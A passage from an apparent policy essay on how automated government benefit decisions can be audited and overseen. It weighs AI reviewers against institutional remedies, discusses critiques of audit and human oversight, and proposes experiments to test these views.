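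The more speculative part of Caputo's article makes the case for technical enforcement. No one can look inside a claims examiner's head, so the law requires her to write down her reasons, and she learns to write reasons that will pass review. Correcting her on appeal may not change her next decision, and it won't affect her thousands of colleagues. An AI system is opaque too, but researchers can examine its internal workings and may eventually be able to tell whether it relied on a forbidden factor. A single correction would then apply to every case it handles. Where the alternative is no review at all, an AI reviewer may be the best option available. Caputo accepts that the methods for aligning and interpreting models may stall before they become this reliable.

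Even if efforts to inspect a model's reasoning succeed, they will show only what the model did with its instructions, and informal influence is often in the instructions themselves. If an analyst deletes "and against" from a prompt, the more faithfully the model follows it, the more he gets his way, and an inspection of the model's reasoning would find nothing wrong.

A third group doubts that the checking achieves much. In *The Audit Society*, Power asked why auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. His subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, summarises his answer. Auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. Organisations learn to produce whatever the auditors can check, which reassures everyone but may not improve the work.

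Critics asked what kept this going. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, points to his later model of the audit trail, in which keeping the trail shapes people so that they go on producing more of it. A caseworker who writes a sentence with a page number for every claim may come to see writing those sentences as the job. But Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, holds that auditing does not inevitably undermine what an organisation values and may enhance it.

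Green (2021) makes a related argument about human oversight. He surveyed 41 policies that require it for government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the supervising that the policies require. Second, the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let vendors and agencies escape responsibility while front-line staff take the blame. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on a mundane reason for the first flaw, which is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. If Mr Halloran's refusal became a scandal, the blame would fall on the decision officer, whose signature was the safeguard but who had forty files to review a day.

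Green's remedy resembles those of people who start with institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. This moves the burden of proof from the caseworker to the agency while the agency can still decide against the algorithm. However, the process is slow, and public approval does not make a harsh system fair.

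Cobbe and colleagues try to combine the technical and institutional approaches in a framework they call reviewability. They treat an automated decision as a process that involves people as well as software and extends before and after the decision itself, so an explanation of the model covers too little of it. They want technical and organisational records, chosen so that a reviewer can use them, from the commissioning of a system through to any later investigation. For Mr Halloran, the commissioning records matter most, because they would show who replaced the statute's test with a prediction about any paid job, and why. Following the framework would give a reviewer usable records, but it would not ensure that anyone appoints a reviewer or that the agency obeys her.

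### What evidence would settle the disagreements

Much of the dispute is about facts that somebody could check.

If Power's doubts are right, an audit will improve whatever the auditors measure and little else. To test this, researchers could pick 20 of 40 benefits offices at random and announce audits of how quickly those offices answer escalations. Outside officers would then re-decide a sample of claims from all 40 without seeing the first result. If the audited offices answered faster than the other 20 but made just as many wrong refusals as the others, the audit would have been a ritual in Power's sense. If their refusals were also more accurate, he would be wrong about this kind of audit.

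Testing Green's claim requires comparing staff alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, on cases where the right answer is known and some of the advice is deliberately wrong. The trial should use the agency's real workload, since an overseer who does well with an hour per file may do badly with six minutes. If overseers caught most of the planted errors under those conditions, that would be evidence against the claim.

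An agency could apply the test Caputo proposes by publishing the hours and money it spends on auditing each system, and how these change as its models become more capable. The figures should include the hours people spend on false alarms, which can easily cancel out the savings from an AI reviewer.

The disagreement between the institutions-first and technical-enforcement views is harder to resolve. The most informative comparison would be among agencies that use similar software but differ in the quality of their logs and in people's rights to use them. If better logs reduced wrongful decisions even where outsiders had few rights, perhaps because staff feared a future leak, technical measures would be more effective on their own than the institutions-first view allows. If better logs helped only where rights were strong, that view would hold. The comparison could mislead, though, because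 agencies don't acquire logs and rights at random, and one with a conscientious director may well have both good logs and strong rights.

Rost also names evidence that would count against his view that disclosure stops working as models become more capable, such as a highly capable system that outsiders could hold to account simply by making its owner disclose more. He rated all six of his cases himself, and the ones with the most capable systems also had some of the weakest institutions, so his comparison can't show whether capability or weak institutions caused the trouble. A frontier AI company under a strict inspection regime that it did not design would be a much better test than another set of voluntary promises.
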